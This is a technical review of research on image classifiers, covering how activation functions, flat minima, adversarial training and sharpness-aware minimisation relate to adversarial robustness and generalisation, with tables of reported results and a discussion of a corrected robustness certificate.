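Most later comparisons use adversarial training and report robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images under attack. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a unit's input can switch its gradient on or off. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that these jumps make it harder to find strong attacks during training and to update the weights.

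In "Smooth Adversarial Training", Xie et al. (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack and tested it against a 200-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a 0–255 scale. Accuracy under the 200-step attack was 33.0% with ReLU, 38.7% with a softplus function (a rounded version of ReLU) and 42.3% with SiLU, which is z·sigmoid(z). Accuracy on clean images was 68.8% with ReLU and 69.7% with SiLU.

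In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but used the slope of softplus to compute gradients. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when only the attack used the smoother slope, to 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9% when both did. The last gain, 3.9 points over the baseline, is about two-thirds of the gain from switching to softplus entirely. The finished network still used ReLU, so most of the benefit came from how its weights were trained.

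### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proposed that the important property is the activation function's curvature, its largest second derivative. Consider a classifier with one logit that is c below the decision threshold at some input. Let g be the length of the logit's gradient there and ν the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. If the second-order approximation holds, no perturbation shorter than

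(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

can change the prediction. For c = g = 1, this distance approaches 1 as ν goes to zero and is 0.5 for ν = 4. In a two-layer network, the second derivatives with respect to the input are proportional to those of the activation function, so a gentler bend should make the network more robust if nothing else changes.

In practice, other things do change. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 under the same adversarial training. LiSHT is z·tanh(z), and GELU and Mish are smooth functions similar to SiLU. The smooth functions appear in order of decreasing curvature, with ReLU as a baseline. The "best" columns give test accuracy when accuracy on separate validation images was highest during training.

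| Activation | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, final test | CIFAR-10, best test | CIFAR-100, final test | CIFAR-100, best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 18.81% | 25.91% |
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% | 18.62% | 22.48% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% | 21.56% | 26.33% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% | 24.27% | 25.88% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 24.29% | 25.82% |

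In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SiLU reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7, but only because training accuracy fell while test accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's final test accuracy was 5.5 points higher, but stopping the ReLU training early removed the difference. SiLU's low curvature therefore mainly prevented the overfitting that occurs late in adversarial training.

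The activation function did not have to be smooth for the gap to be small. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero, like ReLU, but gives negative inputs a small slope instead of a slope of zero. With a negative-side slope of 0.5, its gap on CIFAR-10 was only 4 points.

Singla and colleagues also tested z·sigmoid(βz), which becomes more like ReLU as β grows. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the CIFAR-10 gap from 1.8 to 38.6 points but also raised robust test accuracy from 45.2% to 50.6%. The function with the smallest gap produced the least robust network, probably because that function is so close to linear that the network could not fit the training data well.

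### Recent comparisons disagree on the ranking

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of three families of functions, including z·sigmoid(βz), and found that robust accuracy peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10. The peak was in this range for two architectures, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR datasets. The best setting in Singla and colleagues' experiment, β = 10, is also in this range, because z·sigmoid(βz) has a second derivative of β/2 at zero, which gives a curvature of 5.

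*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven functions and concluded that ReLU was usually best. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the eleven, alongside the results from Yu and colleagues. Both studies used forms of ResNet-18, but their attacks differed, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

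| Activation | Yu and colleagues | Dang and colleagues, fixed learning rate | Dang and colleagues, decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.37% | 67.96% | 50.67% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.24% | – | – |
| GELU | 51.69% | 38.25% | 37.54% |
| SiLU | 48.08% | 38.85% | 45.45% |
| Mish | 48.75% | 42.80% | 39.63% |
| ELU (exponential below zero) | 43.11% | – | – |
| Softplus | – | 49.72% | 58.86% |
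| HardTanh (clipped at −1 and 1) | – | 58.54% | 47.55% |
| z·sigmoid(βz), tuned | 54.79% | – | – |

The other five functions that Dang and colleagues tested ranged from 40.08% to 67.00% with the fixed learning rate and from 43.62% to 57.64% with the decaying one.

The figures from Yu and colleagues are the more reliable of the two sets because they come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. But the team trained each network only once, so the half-point range across ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU could easily be due to chance. They also selected the tuned function from a large sweep without tuning its competitors, which exaggerates its lead.

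Dang and colleagues used a one-step attack and then added random noise to the attacked images, which can disrupt the attack. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack's change to each pixel. One-step attacks may also overstate ReLU's robustness. Xie and colleagues found that such an attack became stronger when it used the slope of softplus in place of ReLU's, lowering a normally trained ReLU network's accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. But the drop was only 0.7 points for an adversarially trained network, so this effect can't explain ReLU's 29-point lead over SiLU.

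Changing the learning-rate schedule moved ReLU's robust accuracy by 17 points and put softplus ahead of ReLU. SiLU was 9.3 points better than ReLU on ImageNet but 3.3 points worse in experiments by Yu and colleagues. The best activation function evidently depends on the dataset and the rest of the training recipe. Theory gives one reason to expect this. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) shows that a matrix governing how easily gradient descent fits the data behaves differently for functions with a kink and for smooth ones, and that the difference depends on the dimension of the data.

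### Why sharpness is hard to compare across activations

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function. Most smooth activations lack this symmetry. For instance, doubling the weights into a SiLU unit and halving those out of it changes the function, because SiLU outputs 0.73 for an input of 1 but 1.76, rather than 1.46, for an input of 2. A sharpness measure that corrects for rescaling in ReLU networks therefore does not necessarily make their values comparable with those of networks that use other activations.

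The size of the activation's output also matters. A two-weight network that uses c·ReLU instead of ReLU computes f(x) = b·c·a·x for positive ax. When it fits the single example x = 1, y = 1 under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is c²(a² + b²), which has a minimum of 2c. The flattest network therefore has a trace of 2 for c = 1 and 0.5 for c = 0.25, although both compute f(x) = x for positive inputs.

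Even a constant shift can change the sharpness enormously. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) analyses the weights of an output layer under squared loss when every hidden unit has mean output μ and the network subtracts a constant b from each. For one output, the Hessian is

Σ + (μ − b)² · 11ᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden outputs and 1 is a vector of ones. Take 1,000 independent ReLU units with standard Gaussian inputs. Their outputs have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the largest eigenvalue is about 160 without a shift and 0.34 with b = μ. Adding a fixed constant to the final output can undo the shift's effect on the function. In a controlled training experiment, the shifted network also had much smaller leading eigenvalues throughout.

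### The limited evidence on flatness

Yu and colleagues found that, in normally trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries was lowest for activation curvatures between 4 and 10. Their adversarially trained networks had the best robust accuracy in the same range. They attribute the rise at higher curvature to the activation's second derivative, which appears in the Hessian. But under the squared loss they use for the derivation, the term containing that derivative vanishes when the network fits the training data exactly. At low curvature, clean accuracy also fell, and lower confidence could have made those networks look sharper.

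The number of flat directions can also differ between activation functions. In very small networks, *Mean Field Theory of Activation Functions in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that some Hessian eigenvalues were zero throughout training with ReLU, but typically not with SiLU or sigmoid. The rescaling symmetry probably accounts for some of these zero eigenvalues, and units that never activate add more.

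Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, tested whether flatter minima correspond to smoother functions for different activations. They fitted networks to eight points sampled from each of 20 smooth curves, using either ReLU or a bell-shaped Gaussian activation. Depending on the initial weights, each kind of network fitted either a smooth or an irregular curve through the points. For ReLU, the average Hessian trace was 31,111 for the smooth fits and 134,213 for the irregular ones, so smoother functions had flatter minima. For the Gaussian activation, the irregular fits had flatter minima, with an average trace of 40,479 compared with 59,447 for the smooth fits.

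MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, repeated the experiment and also measured input sensitivity. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Activation and fit | Jacobian norm | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | First-layer weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, irregular | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
| ReLU, smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |
| Gaussian, irregular | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |
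| Gaussian, smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |

The smooth fits had a lower Jacobian norm with both activations, but their minimum was flatter only with ReLU and was sharper with the Gaussian activation. MacDonald and colleagues attribute this difference to the first layer. The smooth Gaussian networks started with small weights and kept them small in the first layer, so the later layers had to be steeper to fit the points, which raised the sharpness. This is consistent with Ma and Ying's inequality, which multiplies the Hessian trace by the squared norm of the first-layer weights. That squared norm fell about 260-fold, far more than enough to offset the 36% rise in the largest eigenvalue. However, the eigenvalues varied widely between runs, and MacDonald and colleagues caution against firm conclusions.

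The initial weights may matter more than the activation function. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on random labels and then retrained it on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. It fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 82.4% for the same network and activation function without the initial training on random labels.

These results don't establish that activations which improve generalisation do so by flattening the minimum, because none of the experiments includes the comparison needed to test this. That test would require training image classifiers that differ only in their activation function, each with a suitable initial scale and learning rate, to the same loss. It would then compare their test accuracy, the slopes of their logits, and a measure of sharpness that accounts for the activation's scale and mean output.

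## Do flat minima and good generalisation protect against adversarial perturbations?

A network can generalise well yet have no adversarial robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.81% of test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

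A low Jacobian norm doesn't rule out adversarial vulnerability, because the norm measures the average response to random noise. Suppose the logit of the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the gradient of this lead has length 1, spread equally over all 3,072 pixel values. The slope for each pixel value is then 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. If every pixel value moves up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by 0.031. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects add up. The lead then falls by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.018, or about 1.7, and the prediction changes.

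### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. It looks for the weights that minimise the average over training examples of

max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y),

where δ is the change to the image x, and y is the label. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the maximum. It takes several steps that raise the loss, and after each step it clips the total change to the permitted size. The method resembles SAM, except that SAM perturbs the weights and adversarial training perturbs the images.

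*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a setting that controls the trade-off between the two.

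The table applies this split to CIFAR-10 results from Yang and colleagues. For each test image, they measured local sensitivity as the largest ratio of output change to input change they could find within the attack's perturbation limit, then averaged over images. Gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Accuracy under attack | Local sensitivity | Generalisation gap without attack |
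|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 6.2 points |
| Gradient regularisation | 19.3% | 59.4% | 21.3% | 29 | 14.2 points |
| Adversarial training | 16.5% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 26 | 16.3 points |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 35.9% | 48.6% | 13 | 14.5 points |
| TRADES with dropout | 15.3% | 32.4% | 52.3% | 8 | 11.9 points |

Adversarial training reduced the boundary error by 54 points and raised the natural error by 10. The four less sensitive networks all had a larger generalisation gap than the ordinary one, whereas Novak and colleagues found the opposite correlation among networks trained without attacks. Low sensitivity alone doesn't determine robustness. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training gave almost the same local sensitivity, but accuracy under attack was twice as high with adversarial training. Robustness also depends on how far the correct class's score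 exceeds the next highest, as Sokolić and colleagues' margin bound implies.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

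With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is barely predictive of the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is ±1.

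No classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data can avoid this problem. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is correct looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It gets an attacked example right only by giving the answer that would be wrong for the ordinary example it resembles, so it can be right on at most a fifth of these attacked examples. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

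The result depends on how one measures the size of an attack. Changing each of 10,000 features by 0.06 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 6. If attacks were limited by Euclidean length instead, the classifier based on the weak features would be more robust, because its decision boundary lies a distance of 3 from a typical example, compared with 1 for the classifier based on the strong feature.

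Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack changes the true label. In the example above, a strong feature of +1 favours the label +1 by 19 to 1, but weak features that average −0.03 favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew the data distribution would label the attacked example −1, so the classifier is correct to do the same.

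Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes, unlike the overlapping Gaussians, are well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. They prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists for such data. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, one such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attack of size less than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays the same.

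This proof shows only that such a classifier exists, and constructing it would require knowing every image that could belong to each class. The measured separation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because photographs in a 3,072-dimensional space are usually far apart even when they show the same kind of object. The large minimum distance may partly reflect how sparsely 50,000 images cover that space. Paleka and Sanyal proved that even when classes are separated, a network that memorises wrong labels becomes vulnerable near the mislabelled examples.

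Still, the reply changes the question from whether a robust classifier exists to whether training can find one. The adversarially trained network in the table classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Dropout helped on house numbers too, where it raised the accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% without an attack and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack, so the two kinds of accuracy are not always in conflict.

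Adversarial training can improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect mainly on MNIST, and it reversed as the training set grew.

### Attacks along the data manifold and away from it

Good generalisation requires a network to behave well on realistic inputs, but most attacks produce unrealistic ones. For example, suppose a linear network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data where x₁ is +1 or −1, the label equals x₁, and x₂ is always zero. If w₁ = 1, the network is correct on every realistic input, whatever w₂ is. The weight w₂ always multiplies zero, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it at its initial value. If that value is 50, a change of just over 0.02 in x₂ can reverse the prediction.

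Measuring flatness doesn't reveal the problem either. Under squared loss, the curvature with respect to w₂ is the average of x₂², which is zero, so the minimum is equally flat for w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 50. Ma and Ying's inequality still holds because it also includes the scale of the first-layer weights, which accounts for the large slope. Weight decay would eventually shrink w₂, but w₂ affects neither the training loss nor the test loss.

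Stutz and colleagues tested whether real networks show the same division. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. Because they knew the program that produced the images, they could attack a network by changing the distortion settings, which keeps the image on the data manifold. They compared this with an ordinary attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

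As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained networks. Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it, so the closest realistic image to an attacked one was nearly always the original. Results were similar for handwritten characters and, less clearly, for clothing, where generative networks had to approximate the manifold.

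The link between on-manifold robustness and generalisation is partly true by definition. An on-manifold adversarial example is a possible input whose true label is unchanged, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error that the attacker has searched for. The finding that robustness to ordinary attacks is independent of test error is more informative. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large enough that many networks may have had little robustness at all, which could have hidden a link with test error, but the conclusion also held for a different attack with lower success rates.

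This division also partly explains why adversarial training needs more data. A network trained to resist off-manifold attacks must learn about inputs that never occur in the data. On the letters, it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match a normally trained network's accuracy on unperturbed images. Training on on-manifold attacks instead improved that accuracy, especially with few images. For the letters, this is equivalent to augmenting the data with the hardest distortion of each image.

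### Flat minima of the robust loss

The flatness results so far concern the loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the robust loss, the loss on attacked images. The network can also overfit during adversarial training. Late in training, robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested whether networks with a flatter robust loss are more robust. They randomly perturbed the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by up to half the length of each layer's weight vector, attacked the images again, and recorded how much the robust loss rose. Scaling the perturbation to each layer makes the measure independent of rescaling. A second measure used the worst weight perturbation within a much smaller limit.

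Across their models, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case measure. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness, although it rose as robustness fell in Yao and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes. Confidence could explain some of the 0.85 correlation, because a network that is very confident about its mistakes has a high robust loss, and that loss can also change a lot when the weights move.

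Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, deliberately flattens the robust loss. It first perturbs the images with an attack, then perturbs the weights as part of a SAM-like update on the robust loss.

The table shows this method and some of the other changes to adversarial training that Stutz and colleagues compared. Lower flatness values mean a flatter robust loss at the end of training. Early stopping means using the network as it was at the point in training when it was most robust on held-out images.

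| Change to adversarial training | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Error under attack, end of training | Error under attack, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 2.68 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 0.28 | 1.80 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
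| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| Averaging weights over training | 1.28 | 5.98 | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Adversarial weight perturbation reduced error by 8.5 points at the end of training but by only 1 point with early stopping. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest robust loss of the seven and the highest error with early stopping. Flatness therefore seems to reflect how badly a network has overfitted to its attacked training images more than the best robustness its training method can achieve. Early stopping also gives flatter minima, so the effects of flatness and reduced overfitting are hard to separate. Adding unlabelled images was the only change in the table that lowered error by more than two points with early stopping, and it adds information about the data as well as flattening the loss.

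### SAM without adversarial training

If flatness protects against attacks, SAM should make networks robust without training them on attacked images. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that it does so to some extent, without lowering ordinary accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this more widely in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. The table gives their results for a version of ResNet-18 against AutoAttack. The attack's total length was at most 32/255 (about 0.125), and SAM's radius ρ was 0.4. The two adversarial training rows for CIFAR-100 differ in the size of the attack used during training.

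| Data | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, size 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, size 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, size 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robustness without reducing accuracy. AutoAttack includes attacks that don't need gradients, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from gradients that are too small to follow. But on CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a very small attack gave 32 points more robustness than SAM and only 4 points less accuracy. It also needed far more computation, since taking ten attack steps per update requires about ten times as much as ordinary training.

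The attack in these tests is also small, moving an image a distance of only 0.125. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit, moves it 1.74, almost 14 times as far. These results therefore don't show that SAM protects against standard attacks.

Zhang and colleagues use Tsipras and colleagues' dataset to explain the improvement. For a linear classifier, they calculate the ratio of its weight on the strong feature to its total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with attack size ε multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε), and SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ². With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.015, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM with ρ = 0.1 raises it by 0.7%. The theory predicts the right direction, but an effect this small can't explain the gains in the table without further assumptions about deep networks.

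SAM's benefit did not clearly extend to average-case robustness. SAM reached 32.6% accuracy on nine common corruptions, compared with 34.9% for SGD, although two variants of SAM did slightly better than SGD. These accuracies are all far below the roughly 70% that Yoo and Yoon measured for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on 15 corruptions, so the test may have been unusual in some way.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

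Walter and colleagues tried to turn the link between flatness and robustness into a guarantee. They studied the simplified version of relative flatness for the layer that turns a network's final features φ(x) into logits. If w is that layer's weight matrix and pⱼ the probability of class j, then for one example the measure is exactly

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

The last two factors are the trace of the layer's Hessian, including the term that makes a confident network look flatter.

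The argument from flatness to robustness again trades an input change for a weight change. An attack moves the features from φ(x) to φ(ξ), and some change to w would have had the same effect on the logits. The size of that weight change, relative to w, is at most Lδ/r, where δ is the size of the attack, L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features, and r is the smallest length of a feature vector. Expanding the loss in powers of the weight change gives a first-order term that contains its gradient, a second-order term that contains κ, and a remainder. Walter and colleagues argue that the first-order term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves

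loss increase ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²) · κ + (δ³ / 24r³) · k·m·L⁶,

for k classes and m features. From this they derive a radius within which the loss can't rise by more than a chosen amount. Lowering κ shrinks only the first term, so the radius stops growing even if the network becomes perfectly flat. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives robustness close to an image but not further away.

They tested this by multiplying w by a factor s after training, which makes the network more confident and the loss flatter but leaves almost every prediction unchanged. They then tracked the loss as a weak attack moved a test image in 25 small steps. With s = 50, the loss stayed nearly constant and then rose abruptly, whereas with s = 0.5 it rose steadily from the first step. Images with lower sharpness had wider flat regions around them, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

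A flat loss can also hide a vulnerability. A standard attack on a ResNet-18 whose logits were multiplied by s reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at s = 1, but left it at 93%, the same as without an attack, at s = 100. The attack failed at s = 100 because the larger logits made the gradient too small to follow, although every adversarial example that worked at s = 1 still worked. If the correct class leads by 10 at s = 1, it leads by 1,000 at s = 100, and the probability of any other class is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero.

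Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness along the path of a successful attack. Sharpness peaked and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. They call the flat region at the end the "Uncanny Valley". The confidence term explains this pattern, because it peaks near the decision boundary and is close to zero far from the boundary on either side. The loss is equally flat where the network is confidently right and where it is confidently wrong, so flatness at an input can't be used to tell whether the prediction is correct.

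An adversarially trained ResNet showed the same pattern, with flat regions about 20 times as wide. Yet this more robust network was slightly sharper than the ordinary one as measured by the Hessian trace, which was about 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to lower confidence.

### An error in the certificate

Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the guarantee is false because it omits the first-order term. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but the guarantee concerns individual examples, whose gradients need not be zero.

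Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which a logit difference of x·ln 2 achieves. The derivatives of the three losses with respect to the logit difference are then −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which add up to zero although none of them is zero. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 lowers the logit difference by 0.0069, which raises the loss on an example with label 1 by about a third of that. The exact increase is 0.00232, but Walter and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 0.000011, over 210 times too low. For a permitted loss increase of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, although this move of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times that amount.

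The contradictory labels keep this example simple, but networks that fit all their data have the same problem under cross-entropy. With two classes, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the logit difference has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and the second derivative is p(1 − p). As the network becomes more confident, both shrink at the same rate, so the first-order term remains larger for small perturbations.

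A second defect is that κ, and therefore the certified radius, depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding the same vector to every row of w adds the same amount to every logit, which changes no predictions because softmax ignores it, but can make ‖w‖², and hence κ, as large as one likes. In five CIFAR-10 networks trained in the ordinary way, such a shared vector inflated κ by at most 12%, and the excess shrank during training. This defect wouldn't by itself make the guarantee false.

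Opazo's corrected bound avoids both problems. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between any two rows of w. For any change d to the features,

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖·‖d‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖².

In the counterexample, g is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the corrected bound for a move of 0.01 is 0.002317, just above the true increase of 0.002316. The certified radius for a loss increase of 0.0001 falls from 0.030 to 0.0004. The corrected bound doesn't contain relative flatness. It covers changes to the features, and applying it to images still requires a useful estimate of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constant, which is hard to get in deep networks.

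Opazo tested how much the missing term matters in practice by moving the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets along the direction that raises the loss fastest. The size of each move is given as a fraction of the feature vector's length, and the ratios are medians.

| Size of move | Cases where the loss rose by more than the second-order term | First-order term divided by second-order term | Corrected bound divided by actual rise |
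|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The corrected bound held in every case but became loose for larger moves. For a permitted loss increase of 0.1, the radius based on curvature alone was too large for 24% of the network-image pairs. These measurements leave out the remainder in Walter and colleagues' formula, and that remainder could be large in a real network. The measurements therefore show that the missing term is substantial, but only the counterexample refutes the formula as published.

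Walter and colleagues' closed form for κ and their experiments are unaffected, because neither relies on the certificate. Attacks still end in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, and scaling the logits still flattens the loss without removing any adversarial examples. Their claim that flatness guarantees robustness close to an image no longer has a proof. The evidence supporting it is the correlation between sharpness and the width of the flat regions, which confidence alone could produce.

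## When training factors are varied together, which measure tracks test performance?

Two properties of trained networks can correlate because some training factor changes both. Suppose a larger batch raises both sharpness and test error, and neither property affects the other. Networks at sharper minima will then have higher test error on average, because most of them come from large-batch training. But flattening a minimum without changing the batch size would leave the test error unchanged.

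The strength of such a correlation depends on how widely the experiment varies the shared cause. In suitable units, let sharpness be B + U and test error be B + V, where B is the effect of batch size and U and V are unrelated random variation, each with variance 1. The correlation between sharpness and test error is then

variance of B / (variance of B + 1).

If B has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. If a wider range of batch sizes raises the variance to 9, the correlation is 0.9. At any single batch size, the correlation is zero.

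A trend can also reverse when an experimenter pools groups of networks. The invented numbers below describe six networks trained at three learning rates, with and without weight decay.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 15 | 6% |
| 0.03 | No | 30 | 11% |
| 0.03 | Yes | 35 | 9% |
| 0.01 | No | 60 | 14% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 70 | 12% |

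Weight decay gives a sharper minimum and a lower test error at every learning rate. Yet in 12 of the 15 pairs of networks, the sharper one has the higher error, because low learning rates give both sharp minima and high error. Comparing all the networks together suggests that flat minima generalise better, while comparing only those trained at the same learning rate suggests the opposite. Neither comparison shows that sharpness itself affects test error. Mason-Williams and colleagues' matched-seed experiments produced a similar pattern in real networks.

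### Forty measures on 2,187 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 generalisation measures on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They chose three values for each of seven training factors and trained a network with every combination, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so the networks differed little in their confidence on the training data. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000 networks and gave consistent results.

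Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the generalisation gap rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. In the invented example, τ is 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.6 for sharpness and test error. They also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one factor, and averaged the results. In the example, τ is 1 when only the learning rate varies and −1 when only weight decay varies, so the average is 0.

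The most successful sharpness measure was a worst-case measure that scales the change in each weight to the weight's size. It is the inverse of the largest such change that keeps training error at or below 10%. The table compares it with three other measures. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. The spectral measure is based on the product of the layers' spectral norms. The first column of results ranks networks by the training factor alone, for example by assuming that a higher learning rate always gives a smaller gap.

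| What varies | Training factor alone | Scaled worst-case sharpness | Path norm | Fisher-Rao norm | Spectral measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.76 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 | −0.55 | −0.91 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
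| Width | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.24 |
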